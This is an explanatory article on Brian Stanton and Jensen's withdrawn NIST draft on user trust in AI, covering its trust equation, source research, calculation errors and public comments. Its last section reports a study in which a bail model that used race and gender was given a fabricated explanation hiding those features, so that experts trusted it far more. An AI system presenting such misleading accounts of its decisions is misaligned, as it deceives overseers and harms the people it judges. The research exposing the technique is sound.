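# Brian Stanton and NIST's Model of User Trust in AI

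## Brian Stanton's work at NIST and the trust research behind the draft

Brian Stanton is a cognitive scientist who co-wrote a draft report on how people come to trust artificial intelligence when he was at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, Stanton and Jensen (2021) argue that how much people trust an AI system depends on how trustworthy it seems to them for a given task at a given level of risk. They express this as an equation. NIST published the draft, numbered NISTIR 8332, in March 2021 and withdrew it on January 4, 2023.

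NIST is the part of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. In 2019, in response to an executive order, it published a plan for federal work on AI standards, and in January 2021 Congress directed it to write a framework for trustworthy AI. Much of the work that followed concerned how accurate, reliable and explainable AI systems are, while Stanton focused on the people who use them. When NIST (2021) announced the draft that May and asked for comments, Stanton said the question was whether anyone can measure human trust in AI and, if so, how to do it accurately.

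### From passwords to AI

Stanton came to trust research from usability research, the study of how easily and successfully people can use a system. The biography in *Articles by Brian Stanton*, from UXPA's magazine for usability professionals, lists a master's degree in cognitive psychology from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and work at NIST on usability standards, password rules, privacy and biometrics. NIST lists 46 publications by Stanton, of which the draft is the newest. Earlier ones cover live feedback for people giving fingerprints (2011), how well people remember passwords and how badly they type them on phones (both 2014), a framework for judging the usability of cloud services (2015) and a test of a contactless fingerprint reader (2016).

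"Security Fatigue" (2016) is a good example of the approach. Stanton, Sandra Prettyman, Mary Theofanos and Susanne Furman drew on interviews with 40 computer users. The abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *NIST study*, describes the interviews as semistructured, meaning the interviewers had set topics but could follow up on answers. The interviewers asked what people did online, how they thought about computer security, and which security icons, tools and terms they knew. According to *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, a press article copied to a mailing list, the interviews took place in early 2011 around Washington, D.C., and in central Pennsylvania.

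In NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, Theofanos said the team was not looking for fatigue but found weariness throughout the data. Most of the interviewees described it. According to the researchers, people face more security decisions than they can manage, grow tired and resigned, and then put decisions off, take the easiest option or ignore the rules. Some users also thought they had nothing worth protecting. In Dark Reading's *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users*, Stanton gave the example of a person who told the interviewers that thieves could go ahead and take the blueberry muffin recipe. The team recommended asking users for fewer security decisions, making the right choice simple, and designing for consistency.

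Forty interviews can show that a reaction exists and what it is like, but not how common it is, so Stanton went further than the data when he described the finding as one about "the general public". A technically sound security measure can still fail because of how people experience it, and this idea from the study carries over to the draft. "If people can't use security, they are not going to," Stanton said. He later gave a similar reason for studying trust in AI, which was that without trust, the adoption of AI will slow or halt.

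Theodore Jensen is the draft's second author. The title page lists Jensen under the University of Connecticut, while the announcement two months later describes Jensen as a NIST computer scientist. The two ran no experiment for the draft. Stanton called the model "all based on others' research" and asked for suggestions about how to validate it. Until the model was validated, the case for it depended on the older studies and how Stanton and Jensen used them.

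### Trust between people

The draft's basic vocabulary comes from a theory about people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense is a state of mind, distinct from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague without trusting them, only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal and so the employee has little to lose. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring bad news.

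Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a quality of the party being trusted. It consists of the properties that would justify trusting them, whether or not anyone notices. Perceived trustworthiness is the trusting party's judgement of those properties, which may be wrong. Mayer and colleagues built their model on perceived trustworthiness and divided it into three parts. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable. They give the example of a would-be mentor. A mentor with great ability and a spotless reputation may still have no attachment to the junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. If the mentor means well but doesn't know the company, they could wreck the employee's career by accident.

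People also differ in how readily they trust others in general. Mayer and colleagues called this propensity to trust, treated it as a stable trait, and expected it to matter most before the two parties know much about each other. Stanton and Jensen adopted this division between the person who trusts and the impression the other party makes. Their User Trust Potential (UTP) is a user's general readiness to trust AI systems, and Perceived System Trustworthiness (PST) is how trustworthy the user finds a particular system in a particular context.

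They did not carry over all three parts of trustworthiness. The technical side of PST consists of nine characteristics, including accuracy, reliability, safety and privacy. Most of these resemble ability, and a few, such as accountability, are closer to integrity. Benevolence has no obvious counterpart. A user who suspects that a shopping assistant favours the products that earn its maker the most money has a reason not to trust it, but it is not clear which of the nine characteristics would cover that reason.

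Stanton and Jensen also changed how risk is treated. In the 1995 model, trust and perceived risk are separate quantities, and a person relies on a partner if trust exceeds perceived risk. Perceived risk covers the possible gains and losses in the situation, apart from anything to do with the particular partner. A doctor could therefore trust a diagnostic program equally on two occasions but use it only on the one where less was at stake. Context can alter trust as well, because someone who is good at one task may be poor at another (Mayer and colleagues say that "Do you trust them?" needs the follow-up "trust them to do what?"), but the stakes count toward perceived risk, not trust. Stanton and Jensen repeat that trust and risk "are distinct constructs", but they include risk in the calculation of perceived trustworthiness, so the doctor's trust itself falls as the stakes rise. This may be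 a better description of how people feel, but the draft contains no argument for the change, and the theory it cites keeps the stakes out of trust.

Mayer and colleagues offered propositions for others to test and reported no data of their own. They warned that trust would be the hardest part of the model to measure, since a researcher has to measure someone's willingness to take a risk separately from whether they take it. They thought this would need a survey or something like it. NIST faced the same difficulty because it proposed to put a number on trust.

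### What distrust does to reasoning

The draft also treats distrust as useful. Stanton and Jensen argue that trust and distrust both evolved to help people deal with one another under uncertainty, and that distrust prompts people to consider how things might differ from the way they seem. Their main experimental example is a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960.

The experimenter has a rule in mind, "any series of increasing numbers", and shows the player 2, 4, 6 as a sequence that fits it. Asked for the rule, most people guess "add two each time". They can test the guess by writing down other sequences, which the experimenter marks as fitting the rule or not. Nearly everyone is tempted to try something like 8, 10, 12. The experimenter says that it fits, which seems to confirm the guess, but the sequence fits both rules and so can't show which is right. If the player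 tries 8, 10, 18, which breaks the guessed rule, the experimenter says that it fits too, and this rules out "add two". Psychologists call the first kind of trial a positive test and the second a negative test.

Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014), in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, asked whether distrustful people run more negative tests. In their first study, members of an Israeli online panel filled in a questionnaire about how far they trusted people in general, then did the puzzle, writing six test sequences before getting any feedback. Of the 347 people analysed, 69% of the least trusting quarter tried at least one negative test, against 49% of the most trusting quarter. Negative tests helped, with 17% of those who tried one finding the rule, compared with 1% of those who tried none. Yet the least trusting quarter did not find the rule significantly more often than the most trusting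 quarter. This is unsurprising, because a 20-point gap in testing multiplied by a gain of about 16 points in success comes to roughly three points, or about three people in a quarter of the sample.

The second study induced distrust during the experiment. Students looked at a photograph of a man's face, supposedly for a later memory test, and did the puzzle as a filler task. Some saw a face that earlier research had found to arouse distrust, and others saw a trustworthy one. Twelve of the 20 who saw the untrustworthy face ran a negative test, compared with 3 of the 18 who saw the trustworthy one. The difference is large, and it is strange because the face had nothing to do with the number puzzle. Six people in the distrust group and one in the trust group found the rule, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052).

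Stanton and Jensen report that distrust "improved performance on the task", a claim also made in the subtitle of the paper by Mayo and colleagues. The data support a narrower claim, that distrust made people more likely to test against their own guess, and such tests made success more likely. The direct link between distrust and right answers was absent in the larger study and borderline in the small one. Mayo and colleagues also point out that the puzzle suits suspicious people because the first idea that comes to mind is wrong. On other tasks, distrust may lead people to see meanings that nobody intended.

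The equation reflects little of this research. Stanton and Jensen cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann for the view that trust and distrust are not opposites, and organizational researchers who held that healthy working relationships often combine a lot of both, as in "trust but verify". Yet their equation has a single scale from 0 to 1, with distrust at the bottom, and they describe a user with a UTP of 0 as indiscriminately distrusting. The scale has no natural place for a radiologist who values a program but still double-checks it, though radiologists probably should behave that way.

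### From people to machines

All of this concerned trust in other people. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to trust in a partner whom the trusting person sees as having a will of its own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. An AI system is hard to classify as either a colleague or something like the weather, and if people see it as having no will of its own, the theory doesn't apply.

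Stanton and Jensen's answer is a line of experiments known as Computers as Social Actors, which Clifford Nass and other communication researchers began in the 1990s. The researchers took known findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held. They often did. People were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them, and disclosed things about themselves when the computer had "disclosed" something first. The original participants were experienced users, and the programs were plain text. In their review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe a related result in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while software with softer wording appealed to submissive people.

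These experiments make it plausible that people carry habits formed with other people over to machines. They don't show that trust in machines works the same way, and Stanton and Jensen cite evidence that it differs. People tend to expect machines to be flawless, so they lose more trust in a machine that makes an error than in a human adviser who makes the same one. They seem to be more forgiving of machines that are more humanlike. The draft leaves open whether people will keep expecting perfection from AI, whose behaviour changes as it learns.

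Bonnie Muir's work brought trust more directly into the study of industrial automation. Muir noticed that some people used automated banking machines while others avoided them, and concluded in 1994 that the difference must lie in "something they bring to the situation". This is weak evidence for the role of trust, since the people who avoided the machines may simply have liked talking to the teller. Muir and Moray found firmer support in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), in which operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant and rated their trust in its automatic controls. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered them significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

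That last result is good evidence for the draft's central claim that trust depends on what the user perceives. If operators had responded only to how well the plant ran, a harmless fault would not have affected their trust. Muir had also expected trust to grow from predictability through dependability to faith, as some psychologists thought it did in couples, but according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later study of the same task, the 1996 results suggested the reverse order. The general idea of borrowing from research on human relationships still worked. The draft also bases its pertinence weights on Muir's point that the components of trustworthiness matter to different degrees in different contexts.

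Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 101 papers reporting 127 experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. They sorted the causes of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust depends on personal traits such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs, and the system's design also affects it.

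The draft's equation covers all three layers, with UTP for disposition, context for the situation, and PST for the user's view of the system. Mayer and colleagues had also included a loop in their model, from the outcome of each act of trust back to the perceptions behind the next one. Stanton and Jensen acknowledge that people update their views by watching what a system does, but their equation has no term for time. It can't be used to calculate how much a doctor's trust should drop after the program's first bad miss, or how long that trust would take to recover.

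### Reliance and calibration

Lee and See started from accidents. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and nobody intervened. In paper mills, some operators trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

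To explain such cases, Lee and See separated trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of using a system or following its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand. Someone can also rely on a system without trusting it if there is no alternative. Stanton and Jensen blur this distinction at the start of their abstract, where they infer from people's reliance on voice assistants that people must find them trustworthy to some degree. Elsewhere they are more careful, noting that even a user with the highest possible UTP will not necessarily rely on a given system.

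Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust (a narrower sense of the word than in the puzzle experiments). They say trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when a system's reliability drops by half. Their advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

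A general readiness to trust is a poor predictor of who will trust a system appropriately. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who compared people with high and low scores on a scale of complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using. If so, a high UTP would be of little help to NIST in identifying users at risk of trusting too much.

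Stanton and Jensen's equation produces a level of trust but has no calibration step to check that level against the system's real performance. This is defensible in a description of how trust arises, because people do act on their perceptions, as the A320 pilots did. But the abstract also gives the aim of minimizing the risks of AI, and for that purpose the gap between trust and performance is the most important thing to know. The omission matters most for the part of PST that comes from user experience. Lee and See report that trust in websites often depended on surface features with no obvious link to what the system could do, and that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. In the draft's illustrative equation, a better user experience raises trust, and the result doesn't distinguish trust the system has earned from trust that comes from a pleasant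 interface. The phrase "calibrated trust" appears in the draft only in the list of works cited, in the title of a 2019 conference paper that Stanton and Jensen never mention in their text.

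## How the draft calculates a user's trust in an AI system

Stanton and Jensen write a user's trust as T(u, s, a), where u is the user, s is the AI system, and a is the context, meaning the task and its setting. A doctor who trusts a program to read routine scans may not trust it in intensive care, and a colleague may not trust it at all. Everett, Claessens and colleagues support this part of the model in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), where they conclude that trust in AI varies across systems, individuals and contexts. The notation leaves out the patient, though. This is one complaint in *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022), a comment from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

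Trust then depends on two quantities, the user's general readiness to trust AI (UTP) and how trustworthy this system seems to the user in this context (PST). Stanton and Jensen say that the relationship between the two needs research. "For illustrative purposes" they multiply them:

T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so their product does too. Stanton and Jensen describe the product as the likelihood that the user will trust the system to do the task. They warn readers not to take this literally as a decision made by chance, because they use probabilities to express differences in trust. NIST's project page, *AI User Trust*, likewise presents the equation as an illustration and leaves the precision of measurement to further research.

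UTP covers personality, cultural beliefs, age, gender, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. Someone with a UTP of 1 trusts each system exactly as far as it seems trustworthy, and someone with a UTP of 0.5 trusts it half as far. Disposition therefore affects trust as much as everything the user thinks about the system. It seems to matter less when people trust other people. The meta-analysis *How and why humans trust* puts the correlation between a person's propensity to trust and their measured trust at 0.22, so propensity accounts for about 5% of the variation. An earlier meta-analysis that it discusses found a correlation of 0.67 for the other party's ability. The equation could still be right, because multiplying by UTP would also produce a weak correlation if most people had a similar UTP. Stanton and Jensen also concede that people with a high UTP may find systems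 more trustworthy, in which case the equation counts disposition twice.

### Weighing nine characteristics

PST is also a product:

PST = UX × PTT

The draft represents UX (user experience) as a single usability score. Usability has three parts: how efficiently people complete a task, how effectively they do it (for example, how few errors they make), and how satisfied they are. One existing method, the Single Usability Metric, combines task time, errors, satisfaction and task completion. PTT (Perceived Technical Trustworthiness) covers what is behind the interface and has nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy.

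Each characteristic gets a weight, which Stanton and Jensen call its pertinence, p. The user rates how much the characteristic matters in the context, on a scale from 1 to 10 in the worked examples. Dividing this rating, q, by the sum of all nine ratings gives p:

p = q ÷ (sum of all nine q)

The nine weights therefore sum to 1. If only two characteristics matter, and matter equally, each gets 0.5.

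The other number is sufficiency, s, or how good the characteristic's value is for the context. It is the measured value, m, divided by the risk rating, r:

s = m ÷ r

PTT is the sum of p × s over the nine characteristics. Stanton and Jensen compare this to expected utility in decision theory, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability.

Because the risk, r, is the same for all nine characteristics, the formula for a user's trust simplifies to the weighted average of the nine measured values, divided by r and multiplied by the usability score and the user's readiness to trust.

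### The doctor and the student

The draft has two worked examples. In one, a doctor in a critical care unit uses a diagnostic system. She is 56, caring and risk-averse, with low technical competence but a lot of experience with AI. The risk is 10 out of 10. In the other, a student on a college campus uses a music recommender. He is 26 and adventurous, with high technical competence and little experience with AI, and the risk is 2.

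Stanton and Jensen give no rule for turning these personal details into a UTP, and they give neither system a usability score, so nobody can compute T for either user. Readers can calculate PTT from the tables, and T can't be higher than PTT because UTP and UX can't exceed 1.

The draft calculates only the contribution of accuracy, which is 0.011 for the medical system and 0.092 for the music system. The other contributions and the totals below are not in the draft but follow from its ratings and values.

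| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Medical system's value | Contribution | Student's rating | Music system's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 | 9 | 90% | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 | 9 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 | 9 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 | 3 | 30% | 0.010 |
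| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 | 2 | 2% | under 0.001 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 | 2 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| **PTT** | | | **0.074** | | | **0.288** |

The medical system's accuracy comes to 0.012 here but 0.011 in the draft because of an error in the draft. The doctor's ratings sum to 65, so a rating of 9 should have a weight of 9 ÷ 65, or 0.138, but the draft prints 0.1238 and rounds it to 0.12. Other weights in the same table are also wrong. For example, a rating of 3 should give 0.046, but the draft prints 0.07, which is the weight for a 3 in the student's table. The errors nearly cancel out, and the printed weights give a PTT of 0.073.

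On these figures, the student finds the music recommender about four times as trustworthy as the doctor finds the diagnostic system. The difference comes entirely from the risk ratings. Without the division by risk, the diagnostic system would score higher, at about 0.74 compared with 0.58 for the recommender. The recommender scores 30% or less on six of the nine characteristics, and the other three account for 96% of its total.

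When NIST announced the draft, it suggested that the two programs might score the same on all nine criteria and still earn different amounts of trust. But in the draft's tables they match only on accuracy, reliability, resiliency and accountability, where both have 0%. Equal scores can still lead to different amounts of trust, because a music recommender with all the medical system's values would reach 0.43. NIST also said that a music program may not need to be very accurate, since a listener can skip a song. The student in the draft, however, wants to hear only music he likes and rates accuracy 9, as highly as the doctor does.

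Accuracy has a larger weight for the student than for the doctor, 0.205 against 0.138. It takes up a larger share of his concern because he cares less about explainability, safety and accountability, not because he cares more about accuracy. Stanton and Jensen nonetheless explain part of the gap in accuracy's contribution by its "greater pertinence in the music scenario". Turning ratings into shares also discards how much a person cares overall, so someone who rates all nine characteristics 1 gets the same weights as someone who rates them all 10.

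### Dividing by risk

Perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT) can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the risk. A medical diagnostic system that scored 100% on every characteristic at a risk of 10 would have a PTT of 0.1, the same as a music recommender that scored 20% on every characteristic at a risk of 2. Even with a perfect interface and the most trusting doctor possible, the doctor's trust in the diagnostic system, T, would be 0.1.

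Dividing by risk is hard to reconcile with Stanton and Jensen's own account of sufficiency. They say greater risk calls for a higher value, which suggests that a good enough system can make up for the risk. Under their formula, the diagnostic system would need an impossible accuracy of 450% for its accuracy to seem as sufficient to the doctor as the recommender's 90% seems to the student. The division also has the largest effect when risk is low. Raising risk from 1 to 2 halves PTT, while raising it from 9 to 10 lowers PTT by a tenth.

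The ceiling would matter less if risk were a separate quantity, as it is for Mayer and colleagues. The computer scientist Stephen Marsh also separated risk from trust in a formula from the early 1990s, which he explains in eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*. The formula calculates how much trust one has in a situation and how much one needs. The trust one has is a product, like Stanton and Jensen's. The trust one needs is the perceived risk divided by the other party's perceived competence, multiplied by the importance of the situation. Greater risk increases the trust one needs without reducing the trust one has, while greater competence reduces the trust one needs, so one can have enough trust in an excellent partner even when a lot is at stake.

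The literature review in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* reports that studies consistently find more confidence in AI for low-stakes work such as sorting data than for high-stakes uses in healthcare, criminal justice or autonomous transport. This fits the direction of the draft's risk term but doesn't settle where the term belongs. People may trust AI less when the stakes are high, or they may just need more trust before they use it.

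Stanton and Jensen present the equation as an illustration, so 0.1 should not be read as a prediction. They leave open how to rate risk and what scale sufficiency should use. Another scale would change the ceiling, but there would still be one as long as the formula divides by a number greater than 1. The decision to put risk inside trustworthiness is part of the theory, not just the illustration, because they state directly that different levels of risk "will lead to two distinct perceptions of trustworthiness".

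### When one characteristic fails

The doctor gives accountability the top rating because she will bear full responsibility for the diagnosis, but the system's value for it is 0%. The draft doesn't explain what 0% accountability would look like. Raising the value to 100% would increase PTT by about a fifth, from 0.074 to 0.089, which seems small for a change from no accountability to full accountability.

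Suppose, as a more extreme case, that a diagnostic system scored 100% on eight characteristics and 0% on safety, which the doctor also rates 10. Its PTT would be 0.085, higher than that of the system in the example, which is 85% safe, but a doctor is unlikely to find the system with 0% safety more trustworthy.

Adding the nine contributions is a problem because strength in one area makes up for failure in another. Elsewhere in the model, Stanton and Jensen multiply, so a low score pulls down the whole result. A usability score of 0 reduces trust to 0, and a score of 0.5 halves it. A mediocre interface therefore lowers trust in the medical system more than a total lack of accountability does.

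NIST later took a different view of trustworthiness. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a section of its AI Risk Management Framework, says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and that a system must be valid and reliable to be trustworthy. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) rejects weighted sums, arguing that each of its three conditions guards against a different way for reliance to go wrong. A less drastic change is to keep the sum but cap it. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, combines ten scores into a weighted total out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical components scores 29.9 or below. If accountability were critical for the diagnostic system, a similar cap would reduce its weighted average from 0.74 to 0.30, and its PTT from 0.074 to 0.03.

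All three concern whether a system deserves trust, while the draft describes how people come to trust one. People might average a system's characteristics, however unwise that is, but evidence that Stanton and Jensen cite makes this doubtful. The operators in *Trust in automation. Part II* lost trust after faults that did no harm to the plant's output. The caveat that the ratings are illustrative doesn't help much either, because better ratings would change the weights, but the weights would still have to total 1. If three characteristics are each indispensable, a user who values them equally can't give any of them a weight of more than a third.

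### Measured and perceived values

Stanton and Jensen say a system's actual trustworthiness has influence only "insofar as it is perceived by the user". The formula includes the user's judgement through the ratings of pertinence and risk, but the nine values are measurements, which Stanton and Jensen expected to come from standards and guidelines that other NIST groups were developing. So if the doctor believes the program is 60% accurate when it is 90% accurate, her PTT stays at 0.074. Using her own estimate would lower it to 0.069.

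Such mistakes affect trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which trust depended directly on users' estimates of a system's accuracy, and underestimates could cause mistrust. Still, measured values may often be a reasonable stand-in for users' perceptions. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that perceived trustworthiness often rises with actual trustworthiness, although accuracy alone doesn't determine it. The model could also describe a user who reads the measurements on a label and believes them. Stanton and Jensen's reference to the user's perception of "available technical information" fits this interpretation, but it would limit the model to well-informed users.

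This is probably the easiest of the problems to fix. The formula could use the value the user believes is correct instead of the measured value. Keeping both would be better, because the difference between them would show whether the user's trust is calibrated. Even as an illustration, the equation is missing a term for the user's belief, and more precise measurements of the system wouldn't show what the user believes.

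### The seven open questions

Stanton and Jensen list seven questions for further research:

1. Which attributes define UTP?
2. Which measures of user experience influence trust?
3. How do they influence it?
4. How should one measure pertinence?
5. What is the criterion for sufficiency?
6. What scale does sufficiency use?
7. How does one rate risk?

Together, these cover nearly every input to the equation, much of which was openly provisional. A later paper, *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025), offers a possible approach to the fourth. It derives a single score for a language model from the characteristics that users value. On two sets of trustworthiness tests, the method did better than both plain averaging and Pareto optimality, which favours models that no rival beats on one characteristic while at least matching them on the rest. The method evaluates models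 and doesn't measure anyone's trust, but the results suggest that it is worth finding out what users value before combining the scores.

None of the seven questions is about whether the nine contributions should be added together or whether dividing by risk is the right operation. Elsewhere, Stanton and Jensen call for research on how UTP combines with PST, and UX with PTT, so they knew the form of the equation was uncertain at those two points. They don't raise the same doubt about the sum or the division, which produce the strangest results.

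Answering questions about the equation's form requires data on how people's trust changes as each factor changes. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, started from such data. They collected the best-tested questionnaires on trust in automation, identified which differently named factors meant the same thing, and combined the results of experiments that had estimated how strongly the factors predict one another. Their model covers only what people can report about their own trust, not how a degree of trust turns into a decision to rely on a machine. But the links in their model come from experiments, whereas Stanton and Jensen chose the form of their equation first and left the experiments to others.

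## Public comments on the draft and the main criticisms

NIST announced the draft on May 19, 2021, two and a half months after publishing it, and took comments until July 30. It promised on the project page that the authors would "review and adjudicate all comments received" before publishing a final version, but no final version appeared.

The project page has neither the comments on the trust draft nor any replies. NIST was more open about two other consultations from the same summer. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists 106 entries from companies, universities and individuals, and the agency also posted the American Civil Liberties Union's response to a draft on bias in AI. The only full submission on the trust draft that has turned up is the Future of Life Institute's *AI User Trust Comments* (2021), in which the institute complained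 that the notation leaves out the patient.

One other message mentioning the draft came from DeLorey (2021), a private citizen who emailed NIST about both the trust draft and the risk framework six days after the deadline. NIST filed the email with the framework responses. DeLorey thought NIST was really trying to manage cultural evolution and needed a broader perspective, because people behave differently in groups than alone. Neither DeLorey nor the institute proposed an experiment, so Stanton's request for ways to validate the model has no known answer.

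The trade press was unsure that a formula was the right tool. Biometric Update's *NIST kicks off public discussion about creating trust in AI* described the draft as dense and called trust "as unweighable as love". That goes too far, because plant operators in Muir and Moray's study had rated their trust in a machine 25 years earlier. Critics with better objections accept that trust can be measured and ask what the equation leaves out.

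### Definitions and loyalty

The Future of Life Institute asked what the nine characteristics mean. The table of contents in Stanton and Jensen's draft lists a table of definitions, with an error message in place of the page number, but the table is missing from the draft. The institute pointed out that NIST had already defined many of the terms in other publications, and asked Stanton and Jensen to consider whether the terms needed different definitions for AI.

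Stanton and Jensen could reply that other NIST groups were working out how to measure each characteristic. That would solve the problem for the measured values but not for the users' ratings, since nobody can say how much resiliency matters without knowing what it is. The student in the music example rates resiliency 9, apparently because he wants the program to adapt when he rejects a song. Engineers usually use the word for a system's ability to keep working through faults and attacks, which a music listener might rate much lower. The institute also noticed a wrong table number in the text about the doctor's weights but missed the wrong weights in the table itself.

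The institute's main proposal was to add loyalty to the list. It defined an AI system as loyal to a party insofar as the system successfully serves or adopts that party's goals and interests. A diagnostic program loyal to the hospital might keep down the cost of care, while one loyal to the doctor might limit the doctor's liability. The institute wanted the program to serve the patient, as a human doctor has a duty to do. It argued that users are less likely to trust a system they think serves someone else, whether or not they are right.

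Loyalty would cover what Stanton and Jensen left out when they dropped benevolence. They also cite Muir's similar idea of "fiduciary responsibility" but don't include it among their nine characteristics. Later research supports the institute's point. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, and report meta-analytic evidence that both matter. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers but are strongly distrusted, largely because people see them as less moral.

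Stanton and Jensen left room for additions. They describe the nine characteristics as those identified "at the time of this writing", and privacy was a late addition. A tenth characteristic would need only one more term in the sum. But loyalty would be harder to add, because the draft gives each characteristic a single measured value. A program can be loyal to the hospital and disloyal to the patient at the same time, so loyalty would need a separate value for each party.

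The sum would also penalize disloyalty too little. If the doctor rated loyalty 10 and kept her other ratings, a program that served only the hospital's budget but was perfect in every other respect would still get 87% of the highest possible score.

Martha Buyer, a communications lawyer, suggested a different tenth factor in *AI & Trust* (Buyer, 2021). She called it "current-ness" and defined it as whether the product offers a current, sophisticated and solid approach that reflects the other nine factors. Adding it would be easy but would mostly count the other nine again, since it summarizes them.

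### Mood and experience

In June 2021, Masooda Bashir of the University of Illinois, co-author of the 2015 review of trust in automation, called NIST's proposal a positive development. She wanted the user's score to also reflect mood and to change as the person learned how a system performs. In a 2016 study, Bashir and coauthors found that stress can influence people's attitudes about trust in AI. She thought differences like this should help set the weights of the nine characteristics.

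Stanton and Jensen leave the list of user attributes open, but adding mood to it would not account for changes in mood, because User Trust Potential (UTP) depends only on who the user is. A doctor who is calm in the morning and exhausted after a night shift has the same UTP at both times. Making UTP depend on time as well would fix this.

Experience is harder to include because the model would also need a rule for how much each success or failure changes the user's view. Choosing that rule would take experiments that follow the same people over weeks or months. Still, adding such a rule would extend their model while keeping the same user and system.

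Bashir also hoped that people would one day pick their trust settings the way they pick the color of a car. This differs from NIST's idea because the user would choose a level of trust, so nobody would have to estimate it.

### Explanations and unwarranted trust

In September 2021, the Future of Life Institute warned that users may trust a system's output more than its developer intended or thought warranted. Its *Response to the request for Information*, one of the 106 entries on the risk framework, cites the draft and asks NIST for guidance on explaining pertinence and sufficiency to users, so the institute evidently found the draft's vocabulary useful. Better communication may not be enough, however, because a clear explanation can itself cause overtrust.

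In June 2021, Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, said she was glad that NIST was trying to quantify trust but that it should consider the role of explanations, which can make people trust a system far more than they should. The draft treats explainability only as a merit, so in its medical example a higher explainability score always raises the doctor's trust.

Lakkaraju was working with nearly 200 doctors at Massachusetts hospitals. In the latest experiment, the researchers gave doctors the records of roughly 2,000 patients along with an AI system's predictions, and asked which patients would have a stroke within six months. They varied whether the doctors were given the system's accuracy, its confidence interval (a range showing how uncertain a prediction is) and an explanation of how it worked. The doctors predicted best when they had the most information, and their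 accuracy fell when they got an explanation without the data. Press coverage reported the direction of these effects but not their size, so the study is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how large the problem is.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a program for bail decisions that used race and gender. One of its rules classed an African American man who paid no rent as risky. They then generated an explanation, a second set of rules that closely imitated the program's decisions but left out race and gender and featured facts that experts would expect to see, such as earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program if they saw this explanation than if they saw its real rules.

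The deception works because other facts about a person can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can match a program's decisions in every case and still mislead people about how the program makes them. A test of how well an explanation predicts the program's output would therefore not detect the problem.

The experts judged what they could see, and Lakkaraju and Bastani had designed the explanation to fool them. The experiment shows that an explanation can hide a serious fault from people who know the field, but not how often ordinary explanations do so.

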